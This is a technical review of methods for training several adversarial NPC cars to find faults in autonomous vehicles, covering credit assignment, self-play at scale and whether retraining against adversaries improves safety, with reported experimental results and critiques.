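Most of the adversaries so far have driven a single car. According to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), most methods for generating dangerous scenarios still guide only one attacker. But one attacker can't expose every fault. If a car brakes in front of an ego vehicle in the middle of three lanes, the ego vehicle can move left or right. Testing what it does when both of those lanes are full requires at least three NPCs.

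Adding cars creates four problems. The number of possible joint moves grows exponentially. Each NPC has to learn while the others are changing their behaviour. It is hard to tell which car caused a crash. Cars that train together may also block one another, or all ram the ego vehicle.

### Ten cars, ten million combinations

*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) gives each NPC five actions: accelerate, slow down, steer left, steer right or hold the wheel steady. A single controller for $n$ such cars has to choose among $5^n$ combinations at every step. That is 25 for two cars, 125 for three and 9,765,625 for ten. In the 10 million steps of a CRASH training run, a controller for ten cars could try each combination about once, and it would learn almost nothing from one try in one traffic situation.

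The usual solution is to have each car choose its own action. With ten cars and five actions each, this leaves 50 action values to estimate in a given situation, instead of nearly ten million.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, kept a single controller but let it change only one car's behaviour at a time. Each of their two NPCs has six behaviours, such as changing lanes or braking hard, so the controller has $6\times 2=12$ choices instead of $6^2=36$. With ten cars it would have 60 instead of about 60 million. The drawback is that two cars can't start new manoeuvres in the same step. An episode has only five steps, so the controller can't easily make up for this by acting quickly.

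### Learning while the others change

Letting each car choose for itself brings back a problem that freezing the ego vehicle had solved. With one adversary and a frozen vehicle, the rule $P_0$ that gives the next state never changes. Now add a second NPC with policy $\mu_2$. What the first NPC experiences is

$$P_1(s'\mid s,b_1)=\sum_{b_2}\mu_2(b_2\mid s)\,P_0(s'\mid s,b_1,b_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two NPCs' actions. This rule stays the same only while $\mu_2$ does, and $\mu_2$ changes with every update.

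Suppose one NPC learns to brake in front of the ego vehicle while another blocks the lane to the left. If the blocker then learns to tailgate instead, the ego vehicle can escape to the left. Braking no longer works, even though the first NPC hasn't changed its behavior. That NPC's stored experience is also misleading now, because it was collected while the left lane was blocked.

One remedy is a centralised critic, a reward-estimating network that receives the observations and actions of every car. Wachi used this design in FailMaker, taking it from a general method called MADDPG. Each NPC's critic estimates

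$$Q_i(x,a_0,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

where $x$ is everyone's observations, $a_0$ is the tested car's action and the rest are the NPCs' actions. Once the critic knows what every car did, the next state depends only on the simulator's physics, which don't change. The policies themselves still use only their own car's observations, so the NPCs can drive without the critic after training.

This removes only part of the problem. The critic also has to predict rewards many steps ahead, and those depend on the other cars' future actions, which still change as the cars learn. The critic's input grows too, though only in proportion to the number of cars.

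Wachi lets the critic see the tested car's observations and policy. This is reasonable when the car's developer runs the tests, but an outside tester who can only run the software may not have this information. Wachi also didn't test the method without the critic, so the experiments don't show how much it helped.

### Paying lazy cars

NPCs that work together need some form of common reward, and the simplest gives all of them a point if any of them causes a crash. An NPC parked 200 metres away then earns as much as the one that cut in. Researchers call this problem laziness, and working out which NPCs contributed to the crash is called credit assignment.

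The opposite approach rewards each NPC only for its own results. In the reward defined by Ayvaz and colleagues, an NPC gains points when the front of the ego vehicle hits it and loses points when it hits another NPC. Counting only frontal impacts stops an NPC from gaining points by running into the ego vehicle from behind. But an NPC that blocks the escape lane without being hit gets no reward, even if the collision couldn't have happened without it.

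Ayvaz and colleagues add a term to the shared reward that pays for this kind of help. Let $V_{-i}(s_t)$ be the total discounted reward that the other NPCs would go on to earn if car $i$ vanished at time $t$. Apart from a scaling constant, the extra reward for car $i$ at that step is

$$\gamma V_{-i}(s_{t+1})-V_{-i}(s_t)$$

This is how much the others' expected points rise because car $i$ stayed on the road for one more step. Suppose the others could expect 0.2 points without car $i$. Car $i$ then moves alongside the ego vehicle and slows it down. If car $i$ were removed after that, the others could expect 0.6 points. Ignoring the discount, car $i$ immediately earns the difference of 0.4 points, without touching another vehicle.

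Over a whole episode these terms cancel, except for the one at the start:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\gamma V_{-i}(s_{t+1})-V_{-i}(s_t)\big]=-V_{-i}(s_0)$$

With a scaling constant of 1, car $i$'s total is therefore the team's reward minus what the others would have earned without it. A car gets about zero if its teammates would have caused the crash anyway. It also can't earn reward by hovering near the vehicle under test, as an NPC could with CRASH's approach terms.

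Nobody can observe $V_{-i}$ directly, because it describes a drive that didn't happen. Ayvaz and colleagues train a second network to estimate it from extra simulation steps with one car removed. In their tests, cars trained with this reward caused crashes more effectively than cars trained with a purely individual or fully shared one.

### FailMaker re-runs the crash

Wachi instead answers the question of blame by simulating the failed episode again with fewer cars. FailMaker also tries to stop the NPCs from ramming, through the reward each one receives:

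$$r_i^t=\hat r_i^t+\alpha\,\bar r_i^t$$

An NPC earns the personal reward $\hat r_i^t$ for driving properly. In the driving experiment, this reward depended on the NPC's speed and on how closely it followed a path that a person had driven. The NPC earns the adversarial reward $\bar r_i^t$ when the tested car fails, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. An NPC that rams the tested car also disrupts its own driving, so it loses personal reward.

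After each failure, FailMaker re-runs the episode with the tested car and one NPC at a time. If the tested car fails again, that NPC is a class 1 contributor, meaning that it can cause a failure alone. FailMaker then tries pairs of the remaining NPCs, then groups of three, up to a limit $K$ that the tester chooses. With ten NPCs and groups of up to three, this takes at most

$$\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{3}=10+45+120=175$$

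re-runs for a single failure. It takes fewer when some NPCs can cause the failure alone, because they drop out of the later rounds. If four of the ten can, the total falls to $10+15+20=45$. With 20 NPCs the maximum is 1,350. Wachi argues that a small $K$ is enough in practice because few cars interact in a typical accident.

A re-run shows what an NPC can do alone, which isn't always what it did in the original episode. If one NPC was stuck behind another and played no part in the original crash, it may drive up and cause a failure once the other is removed, and would then get credit for the original crash.

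FailMaker next spreads the reward over time. It assumes that the decisive actions happen close to the tested car, so it scores each step by $g=e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two cars. The main contributor is the car with the highest single score among the contributors in the lowest class found. FailMaker divides one point among that car's steps in proportion to $g$.

With $\beta=2$, the value Wachi used in a simpler test, a car at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 units in three successive steps scores 0.135, 0.368 and 0.819. It receives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.62 points for those steps. The other contributors receive reward on the same scale, reduced by 10% for each class above the first.

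The main contributor is the car with the highest single score, so another car can earn more in total by staying fairly close throughout. A car that stays 0.2 units away for all three steps would earn about 1.5 points. The distance rule also gives little credit for early moves made from far away. In Kuutti and colleagues' test, for example, the lead car accelerated away to get the follower to speed up.

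The last component compensates for how rare failures are in the training data. Algorithms of this type store past experience and train on random samples of it. If the tested car fails in 3.4% of episodes, a sample of 1,024 contains about 35 from failures. FailMaker stores successes and failures separately and draws a set share of each sample from each store. In the simpler test, failures made up half of each sample at first and three quarters after 2,500 episodes.

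### What made FailMaker work

The driving experiment used Microsoft's AirSim simulator and a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested car kept its distance from the nearest NPC and steered back towards a recorded path whenever it strayed. The NPCs aimed to make it have an accident or arrive very late. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each car failed.

| Version | Tested car, one NPC | NPC | Tested car, two NPCs | Each NPC |
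|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| Pure attackers | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1, 98.2 |
| Personal and adversarial reward only | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5, 2.9 |
| With separate memories | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.6, 3.1 |
| With reward spread over time | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7, 2.1 |
| With spreading and re-runs | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1, 3.3 |
| FailMaker, all parts | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2, 3.4 |

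As the simple theory predicts, the pure attackers made the tested car fail almost every time, but they failed too. FailMaker's NPCs failed about as rarely as ordinary drivers, while the tested car failed in 78.1% of episodes with one NPC and 84.5% with two.

A low NPC failure rate rules out ramming, but it doesn't show that the tested car could have avoided the failure. In an example from Wachi, the tested car hits a rock and the NPC touches nothing. The tested car may have planned badly, or it may have had nowhere else to go. Some of the failures may also have been late arrivals, which an NPC can cause by blocking the road.

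Spreading the reward over time made the largest difference, raising the failure rate from 5.4% to 42.3% with one NPC and from 6.9% to 56.7% with two. The separate memories added less than 3 percentage points on their own, but 12.5 and 15.3 points once the other parts were in place. More examples of failure apparently help only if the reward also indicates which steps mattered.

The re-runs added 23.3 points with one NPC but only 12.5 with two. This is strange because with one NPC there is only one possible culprit, so identifying it should make hardly any difference. The simpler test, in which dots move around a flat area, shows the same pattern, with a gain of 18.8 points for one NPC and 8.6 for three. The re-runs may have helped in some other way, perhaps by discarding failures that came from random exploration and didn't repeat. The gains could also be due to luck in training, since the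 table has only one figure for each version. Either way, these results are weak evidence that the re-runs solve the problem they were designed for.

Wachi trained at most two NPCs on the road and three in the simpler test, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the method would still work with ten.

### Changing a car's role instead of removing it

Deleting a car from a re-run changes the traffic in ways unrelated to its attack. For example, the ego vehicle may speed up into the empty space. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the car on the road and making it drive normally.

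They start from a network that has learned from recorded driving to predict how all the cars in a scene will move. They add a label to each car, either "background" or "attacker", and train the network to drive attackers differently. Switching a label then shows what would have happened if that car had behaved. If $U(\mathcal A)$ is the ego vehicle's score when the cars in the set $\mathcal A$ attack, car $i$ earns a weighted sum of

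$$U(\mathcal A\setminus\{i\})-U(\mathcal A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad U(\varnothing)-U(\mathcal A)$$

The left-hand term is the harm that disappears if car $i$ alone drives normally, and the right-hand term is the harm that disappears if every attacker does. An invented example shows why both terms are useful. The ego vehicle scores 10 in ordinary traffic and 2 when cars A and B both attack.

| What the attack needed | Credit to A alone | Credit to B alone | Credit to the team |
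|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both cars | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Either car | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the top row, a reward based only on the team's result would reward B even though it contributed nothing. In the bottom row, a reward based only on individual credit would give neither car anything, although each could have caused the harm alone, and both might stop attacking. A weighted sum of the two rewards reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate either.

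This also needs fewer simulations because it doesn't test every pair and trio of attackers. Ten attackers require 11 comparison runs, one for each car and one for the whole team, instead of up to 175. As a result, the method can miss that a particular pair was responsible.

### One adversary against two tested cars

A test can also include more than one vehicle under test. As driverless fleets grow, their cars will encounter each other more often, and a fault may appear only when they meet.

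In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) used a system called MAD-ARL to train and test an adversary at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Two cars driving from camera images first learned to cross the junction over 300,672 training steps. Sharif and Marijan then froze the cars' driving policies, trained the adversary against one car for 57,728 steps, and tested it against both at once.

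The difficulty depends more on the number of cars that are learning than on the total number of cars. Training one adversary against two tested cars is much easier than training two adversaries, because the tested cars are frozen while the adversary learns and a single adversary has no reward to share.

In training, one version of the adversary earned 5 points for collisions and a small reward for going off the road or out of its lane. The other version earned only the small reward. The table gives average error rates over 50 episodes for the two tested cars, where 0 means no errors and 1 means constant errors.

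| Error by the tested cars | No adversary | Collision-seeking adversary | Off-road adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting another car | 0, 0 | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.40 |
| Leaving the road or lane | 0.09, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.38 | 0.91, 0.97 |

The adversary with no reward for collisions exposed far more failures than the collision-seeking one, including collisions between the two tested cars. It drove strangely rather than attacking, and seeing this seems to have disrupted the tested cars' driving. It also caused problems for the car it had never trained against. Some of its advantage may come from episodes with the collision-seeking adversary ending early after a crash, which hid later errors.

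The experiment lacks an important control, a test with an ordinary driver in the adversary's place. The tested cars had trained without a third car, and the baseline tests didn't include one either, so an ordinary driver might have confused them too. Gleave and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation for their robots by testing motionless and random opponents. The tested cars also drove poorly to begin with, as the left-hand column shows.

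### Are two adversaries enough?

The number of adversaries in published tests is mostly small.

| Study | Cars trained or controlled to attack |
|---|---|
| Kuutti and colleagues | 1 |
| Doreste and colleagues | 1 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, CRASH | 1 |
| Guo and colleagues, ExamPPO | 1 |
| *Dynasto* | 1 |
| Sharif and Marijan | 1, against two tested cars |
| *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | One or several |
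| Wachi | 1 or 2 |
| Nie and colleagues | 1 or 2, depending on the scene |
| Wu, Lu and colleagues | 2, with one controller |
| Qiu and colleagues, AED | 2 or 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3, with one controller |
| Feng and colleagues, simpler task | 8, with one network |
| Dual-modal driver model | 12 copies of one network, hostile only near the ego vehicle |

Wu, Lu and colleagues use exactly two NPCs in every scenario because, they say, earlier studies found two sufficient for effective tests. They cite four studies for this but don't test it themselves. The four include a search by genetic algorithm and a system that uses a language model to write scenarios. Such studies concern how many cars a scenario needs, and their findings may not apply to cars that learn.

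Their results are also inconclusive. On a road with one lane in each direction, neither of their two learning algorithms caused any collisions. A third car might have changed that, or the tested autopilot may simply handle that road well.

Crash statistics can understate how many vehicles contribute to a crash because they count only the vehicles that crashed. A car that filled the next lane and drove on undamaged doesn't appear in them, even if the driver who crashed would otherwise have swerved there. Most fatal injuries come from crashes with one or two vehicles, a pattern that NADE relies on, but this doesn't establish that a test needs only a few adversarial vehicles.

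The number of cars a tester needs depends partly on the road. On a one-way road with two lanes, one car ahead of the tested vehicle and one alongside can close off both lanes. If the tested vehicle is in the middle of three lanes, closing them off takes three cars, and hiding a pedestrian from view may take another. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* uses the most influential background cars to close off lanes and hide pedestrians, though it edits the cars' paths instead of training policies for them.

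Nie and colleagues let the scene decide. Their system picks a main attacker $i$ and a possible partner $j$, then predicts whether the partner would do additional harm:

$$G=U(\{i\})-U(\{i,j\})$$

The procedure adds the partner only when a positive $G$ is likely enough. In the invented example, with A as the main attacker, $G$ is 8 when the attack needs both cars and 0 in the other two cases. This is a sensible way to avoid adding attackers that contribute nothing. But the procedure never considers a third attacker, so it can't show that two are enough.

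Two adversaries are a reasonable default because they can expose many faults that one can't, while keeping the problem of blame manageable. This report has no direct test of the stronger claim that two are enough. Such a test would give teams of one to four adversaries the same training budget and count the distinct avoidable failures each team finds. Larger teams might well do worse at first because they are harder to train, but that alone wouldn't show that there are no extra failures to find.

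### One network for every car

Larger teams usually share a single network, as in the work of Ayvaz and colleagues, the work of Nie and colleagues, and the dual-modal driver. Each car feeds its own observations into the network and gets its own action back. The network doesn't grow with the number of cars, and ten cars produce ten times as much experience per simulated second as one.

Sharing doesn't stop the surroundings from shifting. An update changes every NPC at once, so the traffic around each of them changes too.

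Sharing one network also makes the cars behave alike. Two NPCs on either side of the ego vehicle might have views that are mirror images of each other. A good attack might need one to pull ahead while the other stays alongside. If the network has learned to treat left and right the same way and always picks its preferred action, both will pull ahead or both will stay. The attacker and background labels that Nie and colleagues use can separate an attacker from ordinary traffic, but two attackers carry the same label, so any difference in their behavior has to come from what they observe.

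### Self-play with thousands of cars

Shared networks work at a far larger scale when the cars learn to drive rather than attack. In self-play, a driver trains in traffic made up of copies of itself, so the traffic improves as the driver does.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained drivers this way at Applied Intuition, which makes simulation and driving software. One network with about 3.5 million parameters drives all the learning cars, and it learns without any examples of human driving. Each car earns points for reaching its goal and loses them for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and other faults. The simulator runs up to 1.3 million agent steps a second on one server GPU.

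Copies of one driver may settle into a perfectly symmetrical way of driving that works only among themselves. To avoid this, TerraZero gives each car different physical limits and reward weights, which the network receives as input. It also adds road users that follow fixed rules, including jaywalkers, parked cars, and cautious or assertive drivers.

The resulting driver scored 94.19 out of 100, the highest in the paper's comparison, on the version of val14 where other traffic reacts. Val14 is a set of common situations from the nuPlan driving benchmark. The driver also scored highest on InterPlan, which adds construction zones, accident sites and pedestrians in the road.

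*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, tests self-play more directly. Its standard driver learns alone, in traffic that replays recordings or follows an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model. A few cars ahead of it also brake at random, at up to 10 m/s². In the self-play version, the same network drives the ego vehicle and up to ten of the NPCs.

Across six nuPlan tests, the standard driver averaged 93.01 and the best self-play driver averaged 93.11, and each did better on three tests. Three other self-play drivers, trained with various disturbances or extra variations, averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. Xiaomi's team concludes that self-play had no consistent advantage. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the self-play drivers trained in a quarter as many parallel worlds but for twice as many updates.

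Xiaomi's standard driver scored almost the same as TerraZero on val14 with reactive traffic (94.25 versus 94.19), although only TerraZero used self-play.

Xiaomi's team blames the benchmark. The benchmark's background cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so a driver gains little from learning to handle more natural reactions. The team uses self-play for the version it puts in real cars. Its explanation about the benchmark is plausible and consistent with TerraZero's result on InterPlan, but that result doesn't include a comparison with a matching driver trained without self-play. A fair test would put both of Xiaomi's drivers in traffic that reacts more like human drivers.

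### Why good traffic isn't a coordinated attack

Both systems show that one network can control many cars, but neither was looking for faults in a vehicle whose driving policy was frozen. They also don't show that large teams of adversaries can now be trained, because self-play on this scale avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is working out how much credit each car deserves for a shared success. Each TerraZero car earns reward for its own driving, so there is no shared reward to divide.

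The cars also have no incentive to make anyone fail. A TerraZero car loses points for a collision, whoever it hits, so it will usually brake or move over when the ego vehicle makes a mistake. This can hide the mistake from a tester, for example by preventing the crash that a bad merge would have caused.

Suppose the ego vehicle fails only when the car ahead brakes hard while cars on both sides hold their positions. If each of the three cars behaves this way in one encounter out of 100, independently of the others, all three do so at once in one encounter out of a million. Adding traffic creates more encounters but doesn't make this combination more likely in any one of them. Three adversaries with a common goal could learn to produce the combination in most episodes.

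Competent traffic is still useful for testing, because a vehicle that crashes in it has probably made an ordinary mistake. Good drivers could also be the starting point for an attack. Doreste and colleagues, for example, started from a copy of the ego vehicle. TerraZero's network takes its reward weights as an input, so a tester might be able to make the cars drive more aggressively by changing those weights, without retraining. The cars would then be more dangerous to everyone, but they wouldn't single out the ego vehicle or work together against it. For that, they would need a shared reward for making it fail and a way to tell which cars contributed to the failure.

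## Does retraining the vehicle against its adversary make it safer?

Once an adversary has found a fault, an engineer can retrain the ego vehicle on the situations that made it crash. Retraining usually makes the vehicle better at handling that adversary. Whether it makes the vehicle safer depends on how the vehicle then drives in ordinary traffic and against adversaries it wasn't trained against, and few experiments test both.

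### Taking turns and forgetting

In the usual procedure the two sides take turns. In cycle $c$, the engineer freezes the vehicle $\pi_{c-1}$ and trains an adversary $\mu_c$ to lower its score $J$, then freezes the adversary and trains the vehicle to raise the score again:

$$\mu_c\approx\arg\min_{\mu}J(\pi_{c-1},\mu),\qquad \pi_c\approx\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\mu_c)$$

The sequence doesn't have to settle at an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who starts with rock switches to scissors after meeting paper, to paper after meeting rock, and back to rock after meeting scissors. Each switch beats the opponent the player just met, but the player ends up no harder to beat than at the start.

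Neural networks can also forget how to handle earlier opponents. Training on a new opponent changes the weights that encoded the response to the old one. If the old opponent no longer appears, nothing in the training penalises the network for losing that skill.

A vehicle retrained against only its latest adversary can still crash often against earlier ones. In CRASH, Kulkarni and colleagues ran five cycles in which each side trained only against its latest opponent. The fourth version of the vehicle crashed in 77% of episodes against the fifth adversary, and retraining cut this to 20%. But the retrained vehicle crashed in 58% to 62% of episodes against each of the four earlier adversaries, even though its earlier versions had trained against them.

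A simple remedy is to store every adversary in a pool and draw one at random for each episode, so that the vehicle learns to do well on average:

$$\pi_c\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}J(\pi,\mu_i)$$

The adversaries train against a pool of past vehicles in the same way. This is close to the fictitious self-play that Ma and colleagues used for their lane-changing car. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried drawing opponents with high Elo ratings more often. Each vehicle and adversary had a rating that rose when it won and fell when it lost.

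The table shows how often the final vehicle crashed against each adversary from its own training.

| Opponents in training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 62% | 58% | 61% | 58% | 20% | 52% |
| Random from the pool | 31% | 43% | 28% | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| Strong ones favoured | 52% | 92% | 56% | 63% | 26% | 58% |

With random draws, the mean crash rate fell from 64% for the original vehicle to 38% for the last one. Most of the drop came in the first cycle. The means for the five retrained vehicles were 43%, 38%, 45%, 33% and 38%, so four more cycles of training reduced the rate very little.

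Favouring strong opponents didn't help, since the mean rose from 56% to 58%. The 92% is especially odd because the second adversary had caused the most crashes against earlier vehicles, so it should have had a high rating and appeared often.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each method produced its own five adversaries. Adversaries trained against a pool of vehicles may have been weaker against the newest vehicle. With random draws, the fifth adversary made the fourth vehicle crash in only 34% of episodes, less than half the rate under latest-only training. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from weaker adversaries.

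The 38% is also a score against opponents the vehicle had trained with. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't train a sixth adversary against the final vehicle or put it back into ordinary traffic, so CRASH is good evidence about forgetting but weak evidence about whether retraining makes the vehicle safer.

### No collisions, at minimum speed

The retraining by Doreste and colleagues looks like a complete success by comparison. They froze the most effective of their ten adversaries and retrained the ego vehicle behind it ten times, for 2,000 episodes each. None of the ten retrained vehicles collided in testing.

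The original vehicle accelerated to the maximum speed of 30 metres per second within about four seconds, while the retrained one slowed to the minimum of 20 and stayed there. The adversary also slowed to 20, as before, so the two cars travelled at the same speed and did not collide.

The reward explains this. After rescaling, the vehicle earns 1 point per step at full speed in the right-hand lane and 0.73 at minimum speed. Driving slowly for a full episode of 30 steps therefore earns about 22 points, whereas driving fast earned at most 3 because the vehicle used to crash after about three steps.

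Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of speed may count as worse driving, and suggest a smaller collision penalty to make the vehicle bolder. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, and the same rescaling, slow driving would earn 0.33 points per step, or 10 per episode. That is still more than 3, so the smaller penalty probably wouldn't change the result against this adversary.

A sensible person would also slow down behind an erratic driver, but the strategy works here partly because the simulator doesn't let cars choose a speed below 20 metres per second, so the lead car can't stop. The cars began at most 2 metres apart. In the runs where Doreste and colleagues tracked speed, both started at 25 metres per second, so even if the ego vehicle had slowed two seconds before the adversary, it would have gained only 10 metres. A two-second gap at 20 metres per second is 40 metres. On a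 real road, "drive slow, drive safe" might well have failed if the lead car had kept braking.

How the vehicle drives behind a normal driver matters more. If it speeds up there and slows only when the car ahead behaves strangely, it has learned to recognise a threat. If it drives at minimum speed everywhere, it has given up speed for protection against a driver it will almost never meet, like the vehicle in the braking example that always slows. Doreste and colleagues had a rule-based driver from the original training, but they don't report testing the retrained vehicle behind it.

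A collision count alone can't show whether a retrained vehicle drives more safely or just drives less, because a parked car also has zero collisions. A retraining experiment also needs a separate measure of progress, since total reward doesn't show how much came from safety and how much from speed.

### Attacks that stay close to recorded traffic

A vehicle has less reason to become timid if the attacks it trains on resemble situations it will meet. ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, therefore builds its attacks from a model of real traffic. It works in five steps:

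1. The simulator loads a nine-second scene from Waymo's public driving data, and one of the recorded cars becomes the adversary.
2. A neural network that has learned to predict real traffic proposes 32 paths this car might take.
3. ADV-0 estimates the total reward the ego vehicle would earn against each path. It doesn't simulate the drive. It compares the path with up to five of the vehicle's most recent drives in that scene, and checks for collisions, departures from the road and progress.
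4. It picks one path, favouring those that leave the vehicle little reward, and the vehicle trains against it.
5. At intervals, it ranks pairs of proposed paths by the harm they do to the current vehicle and trains the prediction network to propose more of the harmful kind.

The target for the adversary is a probability for each path $Y$ in a scene $X$:

$$P^*(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)\,e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

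$P_{\text{prior}}$ is how likely the path is in normal traffic, $J(\pi,Y)$ is the reward the vehicle would earn against it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much extra weight harmful paths get.

Suppose the adversary's car has two possible paths. In normal traffic, it stays in its lane with probability 0.9, which gives the vehicle a reward of 0.5, or cuts in with probability 0.1, which gives the vehicle a reward of 0.3. At a temperature of $\tau=0.1$, the odds of a cut-in are multiplied by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and its probability rises to 45%. At $\tau=5$, it rises only to 10.4%, so the traffic is almost normal. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of a cut-in approaches 1. A path that never occurs in normal traffic keeps a probability of zero at any temperature.

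In the experiments, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. At much lower temperatures the vehicle learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. At a temperature of 5, the attacks exposed too few weaknesses.

The adversary targets the vehicle's whole reward, including progress, so it can also succeed by obstructing the vehicle. This is useful in training because the vehicle should learn to cope with obstruction too. When the system chose paths by estimated total reward, the ego vehicle crashed in 51% of drives and failed in some other way, such as leaving the road, in 21%. When it considered only collisions, the figures were 57% and 8%.

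### Learning from ranked pairs

The update in the last step borrows a method from the training of language models. Let $Y_w$ be the path that leaves the vehicle with less reward and $Y_l$ the one that leaves it with more. With $G$ for the prediction network in training and $G_{\text{ref}}$ for its frozen original, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

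The loss falls when the network raises the probability of the harmful path more than that of the other path, relative to the original network. This comparison with the original keeps the attacks close to normal traffic. The method only requires knowing which of the two paths has the higher reward, so a rough estimate of reward is often enough. In a check against full simulations, the estimated rewards ranked 80% of clearly different pairs correctly.

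The adversary has to update its path rankings as the vehicle learns. In one comparison, which used a single learning algorithm, vehicles crashed in 25.5% of tests when ADV-0 kept re-ranking paths during training, and in 37.8% when it ranked them once, against the untrained vehicle, and then kept the adversary fixed. Vehicles trained without an adversary crashed in 34.4% of tests. Training against the fixed adversary therefore led to more crashes than training without one, although the vehicles completed more of their routes.

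Keeping the adversary current makes training moderately slower. ADV-0 took 5.9 hours to train for a million steps on two RTX A6000 graphics processors, or 4.5 hours without updates to the prediction network. CAT, an older method that picks the proposed path most likely to cause a collision, took 4.0 hours. In the comparisons below, each method trained for the same number of steps, so ADV-0 had almost 50% more computing time than CAT.

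### Letting the vehicle move first

ADV-0 influences which attacks the vehicle meets. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes how the vehicle learns from them. It treats the ego vehicle as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the surrounding cars as followers. The leader commits to a strategy knowing that the followers will respond to it.

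Let $\theta$ be the weights of the vehicle's network and $\phi$ those of the adversary's, and let $L_{\text{ego}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the losses that each side tries to reduce. The leader learns from

$$\frac{dL_{\text{ego}}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{ego}}}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\left[\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\phi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial L_{\text{ego}}}{\partial\phi}$$

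Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The extra term estimates how the adversary would adapt to a change in the vehicle's driving, and how much that would hurt the vehicle's performance. For example, following the car ahead more closely seems to be purely beneficial if that car never brakes. The extra term accounts for the car ahead learning to brake in response.

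Niu and colleagues restrained the adversary in two ways. The adversary's loss includes the vehicle's expected reward, weighted by $\beta$, so the adversary has less to gain from situations the vehicle can't handle. In most versions, the vehicle also gets five updates for each adversary update, which gives it time to adapt.

These restraints are indirect, since an adversary with a high $\beta$ may simply attack less. Asymmetric self-play, a method from 2024, sets a clearer condition. A teacher proposes scenarios for a student driver and must be able to solve them itself. A cut-in too close for anyone to brake in time fails the condition, because the teacher would crash too. If the teacher avoids the collision, then it was avoidable, at least for a driver with the teacher's skill and information. However, the teacher's ability limits which scenarios the student can train on, because a solvable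 scenario that is too hard for the teacher looks the same as an impossible one.

Learnability-guided training, from 2026, focuses on scenarios the vehicle can still learn from. A simple score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts the vehicle survives. Scenarios it always or never survives score 0, and those it survives half the time score the maximum of 0.25. Choosing scenarios this way may shorten training, but reaching the same crash rate in fewer steps doesn't make the vehicle safer.

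### Back in ordinary traffic

In a test that CRASH lacks, Niu and colleagues put their retrained vehicles back among rule-based cars on a simulated three-lane highway and compared them with a vehicle that had trained only in such traffic. The table gives the share of drives in which the ego vehicle crashed.

| Training | Five other cars | One other car |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 12.4% | 3.4% |
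| Vehicle leads, seven settings | 11.5% to 18.4% | 9.0% to 16.9% |
| Plain alternation | 61.5% | 41.0% |
| Both sides at once | 57.0% | 56.8% |
| Adversary leads | 80.3% | 98.0% |

Letting the vehicle lead avoided most of the damage done by other kinds of adversarial training, but it didn't make the vehicle safer in ordinary traffic. With one other car, all seven settings did worse than training without an adversary. With five other cars, only one setting did better, by less than a percentage point. The adversaries in that setting were so poor that they mostly crashed into each other.

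The comparison favours the vehicle trained without an adversary, because it was tested in the same traffic it trained in. Even so, a developer wouldn't release a vehicle that crashed three or four times as often in ordinary traffic just because it did better against adversaries.

The results against attackers also need careful interpretation. Vehicles trained at the same time as their adversaries crashed in only 6.5% of drives among five of those adversaries. That figure may overstate their safety, because in 93.6% of those drives the adversaries hit one another, usually ending the run before they reached the ego vehicle.

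ADV-0 improved driving in ordinary traffic. Its tests used 100 recorded scenes that the vehicles hadn't trained on, with the other cars following their recorded paths. Averaged over six learning algorithms, vehicles trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of scenes, compared with 20.9% for vehicles trained only on recordings. They also completed more of their routes (74.2% compared with 69.2%), so they didn't avoid crashes merely by stopping.

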